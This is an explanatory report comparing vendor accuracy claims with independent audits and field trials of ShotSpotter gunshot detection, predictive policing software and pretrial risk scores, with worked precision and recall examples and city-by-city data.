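# Vendor claims and independent field trials: predictive policing, risk assessment and gunshot detection

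## What was sold, and what can "accurate" mean?

Since the 1990s, police forces and courts, mostly in the United States, have adopted three kinds of technology for detecting or forecasting crime: microphone networks that report gunfire, software that picks out places or people for police attention, and scores that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Sellers and developers promote these systems with figures for accuracy, speed or crime reduction, which are called vendor claims. Researchers, auditors and journalists have examined many of the systems in live use. Some ran field trials, which use a comparison to show what would have happened without the system. The results were often weaker than the claims, largely because sellers and evaluators measured different things but used the word "accurate" for all of them.

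### Three kinds of system

The leading gunshot detector is ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, a company that was itself formerly called ShotSpotter. Robert Showen developed the software in the 1990s from a sensing method for studying earthquakes, according to *Police Technology*, an overview by Illinois's criminal justice agency, ICJIA. SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the present process. The company installs 15 to 25 sensors per square mile. When a sensor picks up a sharp bang, it sends a server the time of arrival and features of the sound, such as its duration and rise time. If three or more sensors picked up the same bang, software uses the arrival times to work out where it came from. *Gunshot Detection* (Mares, 2022), a Justice Department-funded guide for police, explains that these times differ slightly because sound travels at about 1,125 feet per second. A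 classifier then discards sounds that are unlikely to be gunfire, and staff listen to the rest and send police an alert, typically within 45 seconds. The company added the human listeners in the early 2010s, according to ShotSpotter (2021). It had 178 cities as customers at the end of 2025, and it issued more than 328,000 alerts in 2024, according to SoundThinking's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for that year.

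Predictive policing software marks places or lists people. The best-known product for places, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California around 2010 and borrowed a model of aftershocks from earthquake science. Each square on a map has a background rate of crime, and each new crime raises the forecast for its square by an amount that fades with time. Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* describes the output as a ranked set of 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, for officers to patrol. PredPol was later renamed Geolitica. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that the company was closing at the end of 2023 and that SoundThinking had hired its engineers. SoundThinking already owned a rival, HunchLab, which it had bought from the Philadelphia firm Azavea (ShotSpotter, 2018). HunchLab used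 the season, the time of day and upcoming events as well as past crimes, and it suggested patrol tactics along with places. The prominent example of a list of people is Chicago's Strategic Subject List of 2012, which scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of shooting someone or being shot, according to the R Street Institute, a policy think tank.

Risk assessment tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest after release. COMPAS, a well-known commercial tool, came from Northpointe, which later became Equivant. A foundation, Arnold Ventures, developed the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, between 2011 and 2014. The PSA turns nine factors from a defendant's history into two scores, one for missing court and one for new crime, and adds a flag for elevated risk of violence. Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial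 Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, counted more than 40 jurisdictions using it. Because the PSA came from a foundation, a seller's wish for revenue cannot fully explain the shortfall wherever its results in court, like those of commercial tools, also fall short of hopes.

### Precision, recall and rare events

Every measure of accuracy needs a ground truth, meaning what really happened according to evidence other than the system's own output. For gunfire, the evidence may be shell casings, a victim or a witness. For a crime forecast, it is usually the police record of crime, which partly reflects where officers were looking. For a risk score, it is a missed hearing or a new arrest, though an arrest is only a stand-in for a new crime. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

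Precision is the share of a system's alerts or predictions that are right. Recall is the share of real events that the system catches. The two can differ widely when the event is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that sensors in a city pick up 100,000 loud bangs in a year and that 500 of them are gunfire. The base rate, meaning how common the event is before any prediction, is 0.5 percent. If the detector flags 90 percent of the gunfire and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else, it raises 2,440 alerts, of which 450 are gunfire. Its recall is 90 percent, but its precision is about 18 percent.

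| | Gunfire | Other noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| No alert | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90 percent, but precision is only 18 percent (450 of 2,440 alerts), so more than four in five alerts send officers to a firework or a backfiring car. A seller could also truthfully say that the detector classifies 98 percent of all bangs correctly, although a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.5 percent correctly.

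Precision also depends on the share of bangs that are gunfire, so a figure from one city may not hold in another. If that share were 5 percent, the same detector with the same error rates would have a precision of 70 percent. Human reviewers can raise precision too. In the original example, it would rise to 69 percent if reviewers threw out nine in ten of the false alerts and kept all the gunfire. If they threw out some real gunfire as well, recall would fall.

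Recall is the easier of the two to estimate for a real gunshot detector. Testers can fire guns at known places and times, or analysts can start from shootings with a victim and look for a matching alert. ICJIA cites a 1998 study in which a system identified 72 percent of shots, and a 2002 study in which ShotSpotter detected 81 percent of shots and located 84 percent of those, or about 68 percent of all shots. Mares puts typical recall at about four in five shots, with St. Louis lower, at 70 percent, and Las Vegas higher, at 90 percent. Detectors miss single shots more often than long bursts, so recall on shootings with victims may differ from recall on all gunfire.

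Precision is much harder to measure. Officers who reach the scene may find evidence of gunfire (a confirmed alert), evidence of another cause (an unfounded alert) or neither (an unconfirmed alert). If 100 alerts yielded 15 confirmed, 5 unfounded and 80 unconfirmed, precision could lie anywhere between 15 and 95 percent. When an alert is unconfirmed, someone may have picked up the casings before police came, or there may never have been any. Mares concludes that there is no good way to work out how common false alerts are, though he thinks it "almost certainly untrue" that they form the majority. The "97% Accuracy" on SoundThinking's website is a single figure, so it cannot represent both precision and recall.

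For crime forecasts, sellers have used "accuracy" to mean something close to recall, the share of crimes that fall inside the marked boxes. A 2015 study by PredPol's founders and colleagues, quoted by Upturn, reported that the model "successfully predicted 4.7% of crimes", 2.2 times as many as existing techniques. A low figure is to be expected when 20 small boxes cover very little of a city, and drawing more boxes would raise it. *PredPol is not a Black Box*, a sales presentation by Brantingham, one of the founders, reports 6.6 percent accuracy in the London borough of Lewisham with 1.2 percent of the land marked. If accuracy has the same meaning there, that is 5.5 times what randomly placed boxes would catch. Random placement is a weak baseline, however, because crime clusters, and a pin map of last year's burglaries would also beat it.

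Risk scores usually come with an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the score ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. If two defendants who missed court scored 5 and 3, and three who attended scored 4, 2 and 1, there are six ways to pair someone who missed court with someone who attended. The score orders every pair correctly except the 3 and the 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A judge would want to know how likely a defendant with a score of 5 is to miss court, but the AUC doesn't measure that, because it uses only the order of the scores. If missed hearings are rare, most people with high scores may still attend.

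### Four levels of claim

Even a system with high precision and high recall might do no good. Claims about these products fall into four levels, each of which requires different evidence.

| Level of claim | Gunshot alert | Crime forecast | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: the system senses or predicts correctly | The bang was gunfire, at the stated place | Crimes occur inside the boxes | People with higher scores miss court more often |
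| Usefulness: the output helps the person who receives it | Police learn of shots that nobody reported | Officers learn of a place they were not already watching | The judge learns something the case file did not show |
| Action: that person acts differently | Officers arrive sooner or search longer | Patrols spend time in the boxes | The judge sets different release conditions |
| Outcome: the public result improves | Fewer people die of gunshot wounds | Fewer burglaries | Fewer people in jail, with no rise in missed hearings or new crime |

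Sales material tends to mix the levels. SoundThinking's website lists the accuracy figure on the same page as more precise locations (35 percent), faster ambulances (30 percent), more shell casings (78 percent) and a count of 400 victims found and aided in Chicago over five years. Some of the 400 would have received help anyway, but the count has no comparator to show how many. Brantingham's slides likewise advertise both "accurate prediction of crime location & time" and "a means for reducing the costs of crime". SoundThinking is more guarded in its *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*, where it concedes that gunshot detection "by itself is not a panacea for gun violence". The company's filing for 2024 listed preventing and deterring gun violence among the product's benefits. Its report for 2025 omits that item from the list but still mentions an "overall deterrent".

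A correct output can be useless. The R Street Institute reports that police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that predictive software gave them little new information. The forecasts may well have been right, but an officer who already knows which car park attracts thieves gains nothing from seeing it marked on a map.

Useful information can also arrive too late to change a decision. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, a magistrate makes the first release decision soon after arrest, before staff complete the PSA report. Redcross and colleagues found that most of the change in release conditions after the county adopted the PSA happened at that step. Access to the score could therefore have had at most a small effect on how judges set conditions.

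People can also act differently without the public benefiting. Mares describes a project in Wilmington, Delaware, where police linked their gunshot sensors to cameras. Officers recovered more evidence, but they did not resolve more cases, and gun crime rose. The evaluators thought the pandemic might have influenced those last two results, so the project is poor evidence that the sensors failed. But it shows why the number of shell casings recovered should not be used as a measure of the number of shootings.

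An evaluator also can't infer from the outcome that the predictions were correct. If burglaries fall once officers start patrolling the predicted boxes, the patrols may have caused the drop, and boxes from an analyst's map might have worked just as well.

### Kinds of evaluation

An audit examines the records that a system and its users produce, such as alerts, dispatch logs and crime reports. For example, The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) checked 23,760 Geolitica predictions, each for a particular box, crime type and police shift, against reported crime. Such an audit can establish a lot about correctness and something about action, but little about outcomes, because it usually has no comparison group.

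Comparing crime before and after a purchase does not fill that gap. Cities tend to install sensors where and when gun violence is worst, and, as Mares warns, gunfire may then fall simply because it returns to its normal level. A quasi-experiment guards against this by comparing the results with those from similar places or periods, which are not chosen at random. In Denver, gun violence fell after the city installed sensors, and some people credited the sensors, but comparable communities without them had similar declines.

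Redcross and colleagues compared periods instead of places. They used cases that began between January 2012 and May 2014, before the PSA, to project what would have happened in the following 18 months without a change of policy, and compared the projection with what did happen. The weakness of this design is that the estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Mecklenburg County was also training its magistrates and judges, and its leadership changed soon afterwards. The evaluators therefore called their findings suggestive and wrote that only a randomised trial could show whether the PSA was the cause.

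In a randomised trial, chance decides which places, shifts or cases get the system. Other influences then affect both groups equally on average, so if the trial is large enough, evaluators can attribute the remaining difference to the system. This design works well for crime forecasts because a department can switch maps from one shift to the next. It is poorly suited to gunshot sensors, which need a substantial stretch of continuous coverage, so Mares asks evaluators to include at least a comparable area without sensors.

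A study can be randomised without being independent. An evaluation is independent if its authors do not sell the system, own a stake in it or take payment from its seller. The 2015 PredPol study included randomised trials, but the R Street Institute notes that several of its authors had a financial interest in the company. RAND, a research organisation, had no such interest when it ran a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana. However, the police department there had built the forecasting model itself, so the result is only indirect evidence about vendors' products.

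## Where did the 97 percent accuracy figure for gunshot detection come from?

The 97 percent figure is based on complaints from police forces that buy ShotSpotter. They can tell the company when they think it has made a mistake, and the company treats everything else as correct. In 2021 the company hired a consulting firm, Edgeworth Analytics, to check the count, and the firm confirmed it. What officers find at the scene doesn't support a figure that high, but it doesn't show that most alerts are false either, because officers usually find nothing that settles the question.

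### How the company counts errors

Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) describes the steps. A police force reports a possible error, the company opens a ticket and reviews the incident, and the company then decides what happened. It recognises four kinds of error:

- a false positive, when it sent an alert but there was no gunfire
- a false negative, when the sensors picked up gunfire but it sent no alert
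- a missed incident, when the system did not detect the gunfire at all
- a mislocated incident, when the alert was more than 25 metres from the true place.

The company can also reject the report, or decide that the system was never meant to detect that shot, for example because it was fired indoors.

Edgeworth Analytics obtained the number of alerts, the error reports, the company's verdicts on those reports and some of the monthly scorecards the company sends to clients. It found that the scorecards matched the underlying data, and it calculated an accuracy rate of 97.69 percent for the 672,496 alerts sent between 2019 and 2021. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) applied the same method to 2022 and got 97.63 percent. In both periods, clients reported that 0.36 percent of alerts were not gunfire.

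This check covered the company's arithmetic and record-keeping but not whether the alerts were correct, because the data did not include the recordings or what officers found at the scene.

This method counts an alert as correct if nobody disputes it, whatever caused it, so a city that never reported an error would score 100 percent. If a firework sets off an alert and officers find an empty street, they have no way of knowing the alert was false, so they have nothing to report. Even if they find the remains of the firework, the false alert counts toward the 97 percent unless someone in the department tells the company and the company agrees.

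Police records suggest that forces leave many false alerts unreported. New York officers classed 5 percent of alerts in June 2023 as unfounded, about 14 times the national rate of 0.36 percent. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, the share was about 1 percent. Brooklyn Defender Services, a New York public defender organisation, cites an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts in which 16 percent of Boston's alerts matched fireworks, balloons, backfiring vehicles and other ordinary noises. All three cities had rates above the national one, though they may be unusual.

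The 97 percent figure also combines different kinds of error. Reported errors total about 2.3 percent, so if the false positive rate has roughly the same base, false positives make up only about a sixth of them. The rest are shots the system missed or put in the wrong place. The figure is neither precision nor recall, so a police chief could not use it to work out how many of next month's alerts will be gunfire.

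Edgeworth Analytics tested how much the result depended on clients' willingness to report errors. When it removed the clients at or below the 10th percentile for reporting errors, accuracy for 2021 fell from 97.79 to 97.26 percent. When it instead kept these clients and assumed they had as many errors as the client at the 5th or 10th percentile, accuracy again fell by less than 1 percent.

These tests would expose a few clients that report unusually few errors, but they can't detect underreporting by most clients. If forces generally reported only one false alert in ten, the real false-alert rate would be 3.6 percent, and removing the tenth of clients that reported least would barely change the measured rate. Edgeworth Economics later tried other thresholds for the quality of clients' feedback and found no significant departure from 97 percent. Those tests still relied on complaints, so they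 could not show how many false alerts even the most diligent forces had failed to report.

Both reports have "Independent Audit" in their titles, but the seller commissioned them, so they are not independent evaluations. The academic critics Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) wrote that the methods behind the 97 percent "do not provide a reasonable level of scientific rigor". That criticism seems fair if the figure is used as a measure of accuracy, though it may be a good measure of how often customers complain.

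### The guarantee in the contracts

The 97 percent figure is easily confused with the different accuracy figure in the company's contracts. In 2017 the company guaranteed San Francisco 80 percent. Paul Greene, one of its forensic analysts, testified that year in an attempted murder trial there. According to the San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a ‘marketing’ ploy* (2017), he said that the guarantee came from "our sales and marketing department, not our engineers" and added, "We need to give them a number." Ralph Clark, the chief executive, told the newspaper that the 80 percent was a "subscription warranty" and that customers usually got far better results.

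In 2021 the news outlet Vice published a story about ShotSpotter, and the company sued for defamation. It complained, among other things, that Vice had misused this testimony to claim that the marketing department invented its accuracy rates. ShotSpotter argued that Greene had been talking only about the minimum it promised to customers, and that it based its actual rates on recorded detections. The Examiner's account supports the company on this point, because it shows Greene explaining where the guarantee came from. His testimony is not evidence that anyone made up the 97 percent figure.

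The guarantee has since risen to 90 percent. New York's contract requires the system to detect 90 percent of outdoor, unsuppressed gunfire above .25 calibre in the covered areas, and to place it within 25 metres. That sounds like recall, but the formula measures something else. It appears in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024:

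alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed incidents + false negatives)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, and police knew of 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives. The score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78 percent. To measure recall, the formula would have to count only the alerts for actual gunfire. If, hypothetically, 60 of the 105 alerts were for gunfire, recall would be 60 ÷ 90, or 67 percent.

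False alerts raise the score under this formula. Another 165 alerts for fireworks would have brought Manhattan's result for that month to 270 ÷ 300, or exactly 90 percent. The company thus has a reason to send an alert when its reviewers are in doubt, though the money at stake is modest. If a borough falls short in two months of a quarter, the company owes the police two weeks' fees for that borough, which for Manhattan is $23,173 according to SoundThinking (2024).

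### What happened to 940 alerts in New York

The comptroller's auditors also looked at what police found when they answered the alerts. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 (13 percent) as shootings, classed 47 (5 percent) as unfounded and could not confirm the other 771 (82 percent).

The lowest figure is 13 percent, the 122 confirmed alerts divided by all 940. The comptroller's office led with this figure. It is a reasonable measure of how often an alert gives police something to work with on the day, but treating it as precision means assuming that every unconfirmed alert was false.

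Leaving out the unconfirmed alerts gives 122 ÷ 169, or 72 percent. This would be a good estimate of precision if the 771 unconfirmed alerts contained the same mix of gunfire and other noise as the resolved ones, but there is no particular reason to think they did. Gunfire can leave casings, bullet holes and victims, whereas a backfiring car leaves nothing. If police are better at recognising gunfire than its absence, 72 percent is too high.

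Counting every alert except the 47 unfounded ones as correct gives a precision of 893 ÷ 940, or 95 percent, the highest these records allow. The 97 percent figure is based on the same assumption, that an alert is correct unless someone shows it was wrong.

The missing piece of information is how often real gunfire leaves evidence that police then find. Each possible answer implies a different precision, assuming that the 122 confirmed alerts really were shootings:

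| If police find evidence of this share of real shootings | Real shootings among the 940 alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 122 | 13% |
| 50% | 244 | 26% |
| 25% | 488 | 52% |
| 18% | 678 | 72% |
| 14% | 893 | 95% |

If the 97 percent figure is right for this sample, New York police find evidence of only about one in seven real shootings. That is possible, but it would mean that the system gives detectives much less than the sales material suggests.

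Even the lower bound of 13 percent is somewhat uncertain. The police department told the auditors that some alerts are confirmed later, during an investigation, and that it does not track these, which would raise the figure. But a 911 call reporting a shooting was enough to confirm an alert, so the figure may include fireworks that both the system and a caller mistook for gunfire. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 89 had a separate 911 call. The other 33, or one in 28 alerts, are the clearest cases in which the system alerted police to a shooting that nobody had reported.

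June 2023 was not an outlier. The auditors found confirmation rates between 8 and 20 percent in the eight months they examined. They chose those months by judgement, not at random, but Brooklyn Defender Services later obtained the police department's spreadsheet for March 2015 to August 2024. It listed 75,266 alerts, of which police had confirmed 16.57 percent. The organisation defends people whom police arrest and wants the city to drop the system, so it has an interest in a low figure, but the counts are the police department's. The spreadsheet marks each alert only as "TRUE" or "FALSE", and "FALSE" covers both alerts that police could not confirm and those they knew to be wrong.

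### Chicago, Winston-Salem and Durham

Accounts of Chicago's audit often give the wrong denominator, partly because the audit's own summary does. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covered January 2020 to May 2021. Police answered 50,176 alerts in that time, and the city's records give an outcome for 41,830 of them. In 4,556 cases the outcome was a report of a crime that probably involved a gun. The summary describes these as 4,556 "of those 41,830", or 9.1 percent, but 9.1 percent is the share of all 50,176 alerts. The share of the 41,830 is 10.9 percent, as the body of the audit correctly states.

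The second figure is better for judging what police found, since the first treats 8,346 missing outcomes as if officers had found nothing. Neither figure measures precision. The auditors relied on the charge in the case report, and the charges they counted included illegal gun possession, so an officer who answered a false alert and happened to arrest someone carrying a pistol would have added to the 4,556. The auditors also kept 8,379 records that the city had tagged as duplicates, because dropping them would have lost useful information. If police filed one report for several alerts about the same shooting, keeping the duplicates would make the rate look lower than it was.

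The inspector general concluded that responses "rarely produce documented evidence" of a gun-related crime, and the data support this cautious conclusion. Lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, had analysed records from July 2019 to April 2021 for a brief supporting a criminal defendant. They found that 85.6 percent of responses led to no criminal case report of any kind. The equivalent share in the inspector general's data was similar, at 86.8 percent of alerts with a recorded outcome. But the center went further than the inspector general by describing more than 40,000 of these responses as "unfounded", when most were only unconfirmed.

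The company commissioned a critique of this study too. According to Business Wire's *Edgeworth Analytics Publishes Report Finding Critical Flaws in MacArthur Justice Center Study*, Edgeworth objected that dispatch records are incomplete and are not enough on their own to assess how well the system works. The objection is correct, and it applies at least as strongly to a file of customer complaints.

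Winston-Salem's results look much better for the company. *The Impact of ShotSpotter Deployment in Winston-Salem, NC* (Mares and Buettner, 2024) examined 3,658 alerts with complete data between August 2021 and January 2024. Police found evidence of gunfire for 1,614 of them, or 44 percent, and recovered casings at 1,372. Police could not reach a conclusion about 1,995 and knew of only 40 false positives. Almost 98 percent of the resolved alerts were gunfire, compared with 72 percent in New York.

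Part of the difference may come from where the sensors are. Winston-Salem put them in the three square miles with the city's densest gun crime, while New York's network covers about 90 square miles in five boroughs, so gunfire may be a larger share of the loud noises in Winston-Salem. The two police departments may also search differently or have different rules for calling an alert unfounded, and the published counts are not enough to separate these explanations. Whatever its cause, the difference weakens both sides' arguments. Brooklyn Defender Services argues that confirmation rates are so consistently low across cities that the technology must be at fault, but its comparison does not include Winston-Salem. The company cannot justify applying one national figure to cities whose records differ this much.

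In Durham, also in North Carolina, researchers at Duke University looked separately at alerts with and without a 911 call. Axios' *How ShotSpotter did in Durham during its one-year pilot* (2024) reports that the system produced 1,416 alerts in that year. Nobody called 911 about 825 of them, and 91 percent of those 825 led to no crime report. Alerts without a 911 call matter most to a buyer, because a system that only detects shootings residents already report is hard to justify. Many of the alerts that led to no crime report may not have been gunfire, or they may have been small incidents. In Winston-Salem, each additional round made a call from a resident about 10 percent more likely, so shootings that nobody reports tend to involve fewer rounds and would leave fewer casings to find.

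### "Absence of evidence"

The company's main defence is that missing shell casings do not prove there was no shot. In a letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking pointed out that revolvers keep their casings, casings from shots fired inside a car stay in the car, and shooters pick up casings because police can trace them. Victims who can walk often leave. Witnesses may refuse to talk, and many alerts come at night, when officers have little access to private cameras.

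All of this is true, and it defeats any claim that 87 percent of New York's alerts were false. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* notes that few alerts are demonstrably incorrect but many are unproductive. But these points don't establish that the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire. They explain why the records can't settle the question, so the records can't support a figure of 97 percent either.

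To fill the gap, the company attached several recordings to the letter, all from alerts that New York police had failed to confirm, and said that even an untrained listener would recognise the gunshots. Some unconfirmed alerts are very likely obvious gunfire, but the company chose these examples, and a random sample judged by outside listeners would have been far more persuasive. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* makes the stronger claim that an alert "is, itself, digital evidence that gunfire occurred". A recording is evidence of a noise, but the company's software and staff have to judge whether that noise was a gunshot, so their judgment cannot also be the ground truth for testing them.

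Comparing alerts with 911 calls is one of two ways to partly get around the problem of missing casings, since shooters pick up their casings whether or not a microphone detected the shots. *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, a researcher's article in the Michigan Chronicle, reports that shots-fired incidents in Kansas City's ShotSpotter area were 15 percent more likely than 911 calls to end without confirmed evidence of gunfire. The researcher considers false alerts a viable explanation but did not have the data to test it. Smaller shootings that no one reports could also produce this result.

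New York's alerts rise by 200 to 250 percent around July 4 and by 175 to 375 percent around New Year's Eve, and Brooklyn Defender Services found that the confirmation rate drops on the same dates. Because fireworks are more common then, the drop is the best sign in the New York data that a good many fireworks get past the company's reviewers. It does not measure the number of false alerts, because people also fire guns in celebration and officers with many more calls to answer have less time to search.

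### Test firings and missed shots

High detection figures also come from test firings. Mares and Buettner, for example, cite a 2002 trial by Watkins and colleagues in which the system identified over 80 percent of gunfire. Such a trial measures recall but not precision, because every bang in the test is a gunshot and the system has no chance to raise a false alert.

Test conditions are also easier than real ones. Testers choose outdoor positions inside the coverage area and use guns the system is designed to detect. If the company's reviewers know about the test, they will expect gunfire. Real shooters also fire indoors and from vehicles, and Mares and Buettner list both among the shots these systems have trouble detecting. Test results can also go out of date. Greene testified in 2017 that nobody had retested the 46 sensors in San Francisco's Western Addition since they were installed, although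 new buildings had gone up and trees had grown. In the case on trial, the first alert had placed the shooting about a block from where it happened.

New York's records give a rough idea of what share of shootings the system detects in everyday use. In Manhattan in 2022, it failed to report 213 shootings that police learned of in other ways. It missed 156 outright, and the company had the other 57 in its data but sent no alert. The system fell short of the 90 percent standard in Manhattan in eight months that year. The company blamed background noise, dense building and the type of construction in Harlem, and moved or replaced sensors. By the first half of 2023, the system was above 90 percent in the borough by the contract's formula.

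That formula counts all 1,518 of Manhattan's alerts for the year as detected gunfire, which gives a score of 88 percent. A fairer calculation would compare confirmed misses with confirmed detections only. If police confirmed Manhattan's alerts at the citywide rate of 16.57 percent, about 250 were confirmed shootings. The system would then have caught about 250 of 465 confirmed shootings, or 54 percent. This is a crude estimate for the worst borough, and Manhattan's own confirmation rate may have been higher, but it is well below both the contract score and the result of the 2002 trial.

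The count of misses is incomplete, because a miss is recorded only if police hear of the shooting from someone else. SoundThinking says that 75 to 80 percent of shootings in New York go unreported to 911. If that were also true of the shootings its sensors missed, the 213 known misses in Manhattan would imply a total of about 850 to 1,065. The company uses the low reporting rate to explain why so few alerts have a matching call, but its performance score is correct only if police hear about every miss.

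The share of shootings reported to 911 is also uncertain. In New York, 27 percent of confirmed shootings in June 2023 had no 911 call, but that figure is bound to be low because a call could itself confirm the alert. Edgeworth's reports open with an estimate that 88 percent of gunfire goes unreported, which is higher than the company's estimate and comes from research on Washington, DC, published by the Brookings Institution. That research counted gunfire using ShotSpotter alerts, so a firework that set off an alert and prompted no call would have been counted as an unreported shooting.

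## Did gunshot detection speed up police, solve cases or reduce shootings?

Police usually reached gunfire sooner when a sensor reported it than when a resident called 911, and in some cities they collected more shell casings and guns. Researchers have not found that police solved more cases, and most found no drop in shootings. In Chicago, the time officers spent on alerts seems to have delayed their response to other emergencies. Limited evidence suggests that quicker help keeps some gunshot victims alive, which would be the best reason to buy the system.

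### Philadelphia's partly randomised trial

Only one of these studies, *A partially randomized field experiment on the effect of an acoustic gunshot* (Ratcliffe, Lattanzio and colleagues, 2018), chose sensor locations at random, and only partly. It tested SENTRI, a different product from ShotSpotter, in Philadelphia. Each SENTRI sensor sits beside a street camera and turns it toward a bang. A police analyst then watches the video and reports the incident. Three of the four authors worked for the Philadelphia police, who were the system's buyer, not its seller.

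The researchers sorted 40 camera sites into 20 pairs with similar gun crime, income and land use, then chose at random which site in each pair would get a sensor. During installation, engineers found some of the chosen sites unsuitable, so the city put the sensor at the other site in the pair. One camera failed, and a driver knocked down a pole that carried another. Through a misunderstanding, the city also put sensors at both sites in two pairs, and the researchers had to find new comparison sites for all four. Only eight of the 17 pairs in the final analysis followed the random draw. In five, the sensor had gone to the other site, and four were new matches. The swaps could bias the comparison, because whatever made a site unsuitable for a sensor might also affect how much gunfire police record there.

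The researchers counted incidents within 900 feet of each site for 248 days before and 248 days after the sensors went live. Recorded gunshot incidents rose by 259 percent relative to the comparison sites. Confirmed incidents rose by 18 percent, but the confidence interval, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 39 percent fall to a 129 percent rise.

Police clearly had far more incidents to attend, but there was no clear increase in confirmed gunfire. The trial is weak evidence on whether sensors prevent shootings, because confirmed incidents can rise when police learn of more gunfire and fall when there is less of it, and these effects could cancel out. The increase in recorded incidents may be larger or smaller with ShotSpotter, because company staff review ShotSpotter alerts but did not review SENTRI's.

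### How quickly did officers arrive?

The most detailed evidence on response times comes from *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence in Kansas City* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), a federally funded study of ShotSpotter in Kansas City and Chicago. Officers don't always report accurately when they reach a scene, so the researchers used GPS records from patrol cars. They measured the time from when a car first came within 500 metres of the reported location to when it parked for about 100 seconds. This removes differences in how far officers had to drive and mostly leaves the time they needed to find the right place.

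The figures below are for gunfire with no known victim.

| | Kansas City, alert | Kansas City, 911 call | Chicago, alert | Chicago, 911 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents where a car stopped | 93.9% | 90.6% | 74.2% | 61.0% |
| Average distance between the reported location and the parked car | 36 m | 55 m | 26 m | 31 m |
| Average time from 500 m away to arrival | 267 s | 391 s | 139 s | 149 s |

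Officers saved about two minutes on the last 500 metres in Kansas City, but only ten seconds in Chicago. For shootings with victims, the Kansas City times cover only nine fatal and 15 non-fatal cases with an alert, which is too few to draw conclusions from. Officers were much faster to the fatal shootings and slower to the non-fatal ones.

The distances are weaker evidence than they look. An alert gives officers a dot on a map, and Chicago's officers have instructions to search within 25 metres of it, so they will tend to park near the dot whether or not anyone fired a gun there.

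In Kansas City, alerts also arrived an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call, according to SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, which cites work by the same researchers. That average covers only gunfire that somebody reported to 911. When nobody calls, police would not have come without the alert, so there is no other response time to compare.

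SoundThinking lists six studies that found faster responses. Most compare incidents that began with an alert to those that began with a call, which may differ in other ways. In Denver, police reached alerts 14 to 26 percent faster than calls, depending on the type of call, while Milwaukee's results were mixed. Philip Cook of Duke University and Adam Soliman of Clemson University used a better comparison in their evaluation of Durham's pilot, between the pilot area and the rest of the city. The median response time improved by about 1.2 minutes more in the pilot area. Cook described this as a little over a minute out of about five, and said that very slow responses became much rarer.

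The company's list leaves out less favourable results. An evaluation of the expanded system in St. Louis, cited by Piza and colleagues, found that police took longer both to dispatch officers to alerts and to reach the scene. In Detroit, Kinsman and colleagues found no meaningful effect on response times, according to *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a 2026 brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School that urged the city not to renew its contract. Saving a minute or so seems realistic where a police department manages the system well, but a buyer can't count on it.

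### More evidence, but no more solved cases

To find out whether faster arrival did any good, Piza and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened on the same streets without sensors. Instead of looking for one similar neighbourhood, they assembled a comparison area from pieces of the rest of the city. In Kansas City they did it as follows:

1. They divided the city into 33,848 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. Sensors covered 1,597 of them.
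2. They described every segment by 18 characteristics, including its earlier shootings, gun recoveries and arrests, its police cameras and the level of poverty around it.
3. They gave each uncovered segment a weight, chosen so that the weighted totals matched those of the covered area. The covered streets had seen 84 fatal shootings before the sensors arrived, for example, so the weighted segments had to add up to 84 as well.
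4. They kept the same weights for the period after installation, added up what happened in each area, and subtracted one total from the other.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation 250 times for made-up coverage areas that had no sensors. The method matches the two areas on their recorded past, but they can still diverge afterwards. If the police later changed how they worked in the covered area for some other reason, the result would look like an effect of the sensors.

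The results cover more than seven years, from September 2012 to the end of 2019:

| Outcome in Kansas City | Covered area | Comparison area | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic evidence collected | 476 | 365 | +30.4% | +7.4% to +59.1% |
| Guns recovered | 1,939 | 1,744 | +11.2% | −0.3% to +24.3% |
| 911 calls about shots fired | 5,665 | 7,286 | −22.2% | −29.2% to −14.1% |
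| Fatal shootings | 107 | 108 | −1.2% | −25.5% to +31.1% |
| Non-fatal shootings | 389 | 395 | −1.4% | −24.2% to +15.0% |
| Gun assaults and robberies | 1,768 | 1,784 | −0.9% | −10.2% to +8.0% |

The increase in ballistic evidence is the clearest benefit in the study. This evidence, mainly casings, goes into a federal database that can link a gun to several crimes. However, the sensors may not account for the whole increase. The amount of evidence was also about 30 percent higher in the quarter mile around the covered area than in a comparison area constructed the same way. Piza and colleagues interpret this as the benefit spreading outward, but it could also mean that police were putting more effort into gun crime across that whole part of the city.

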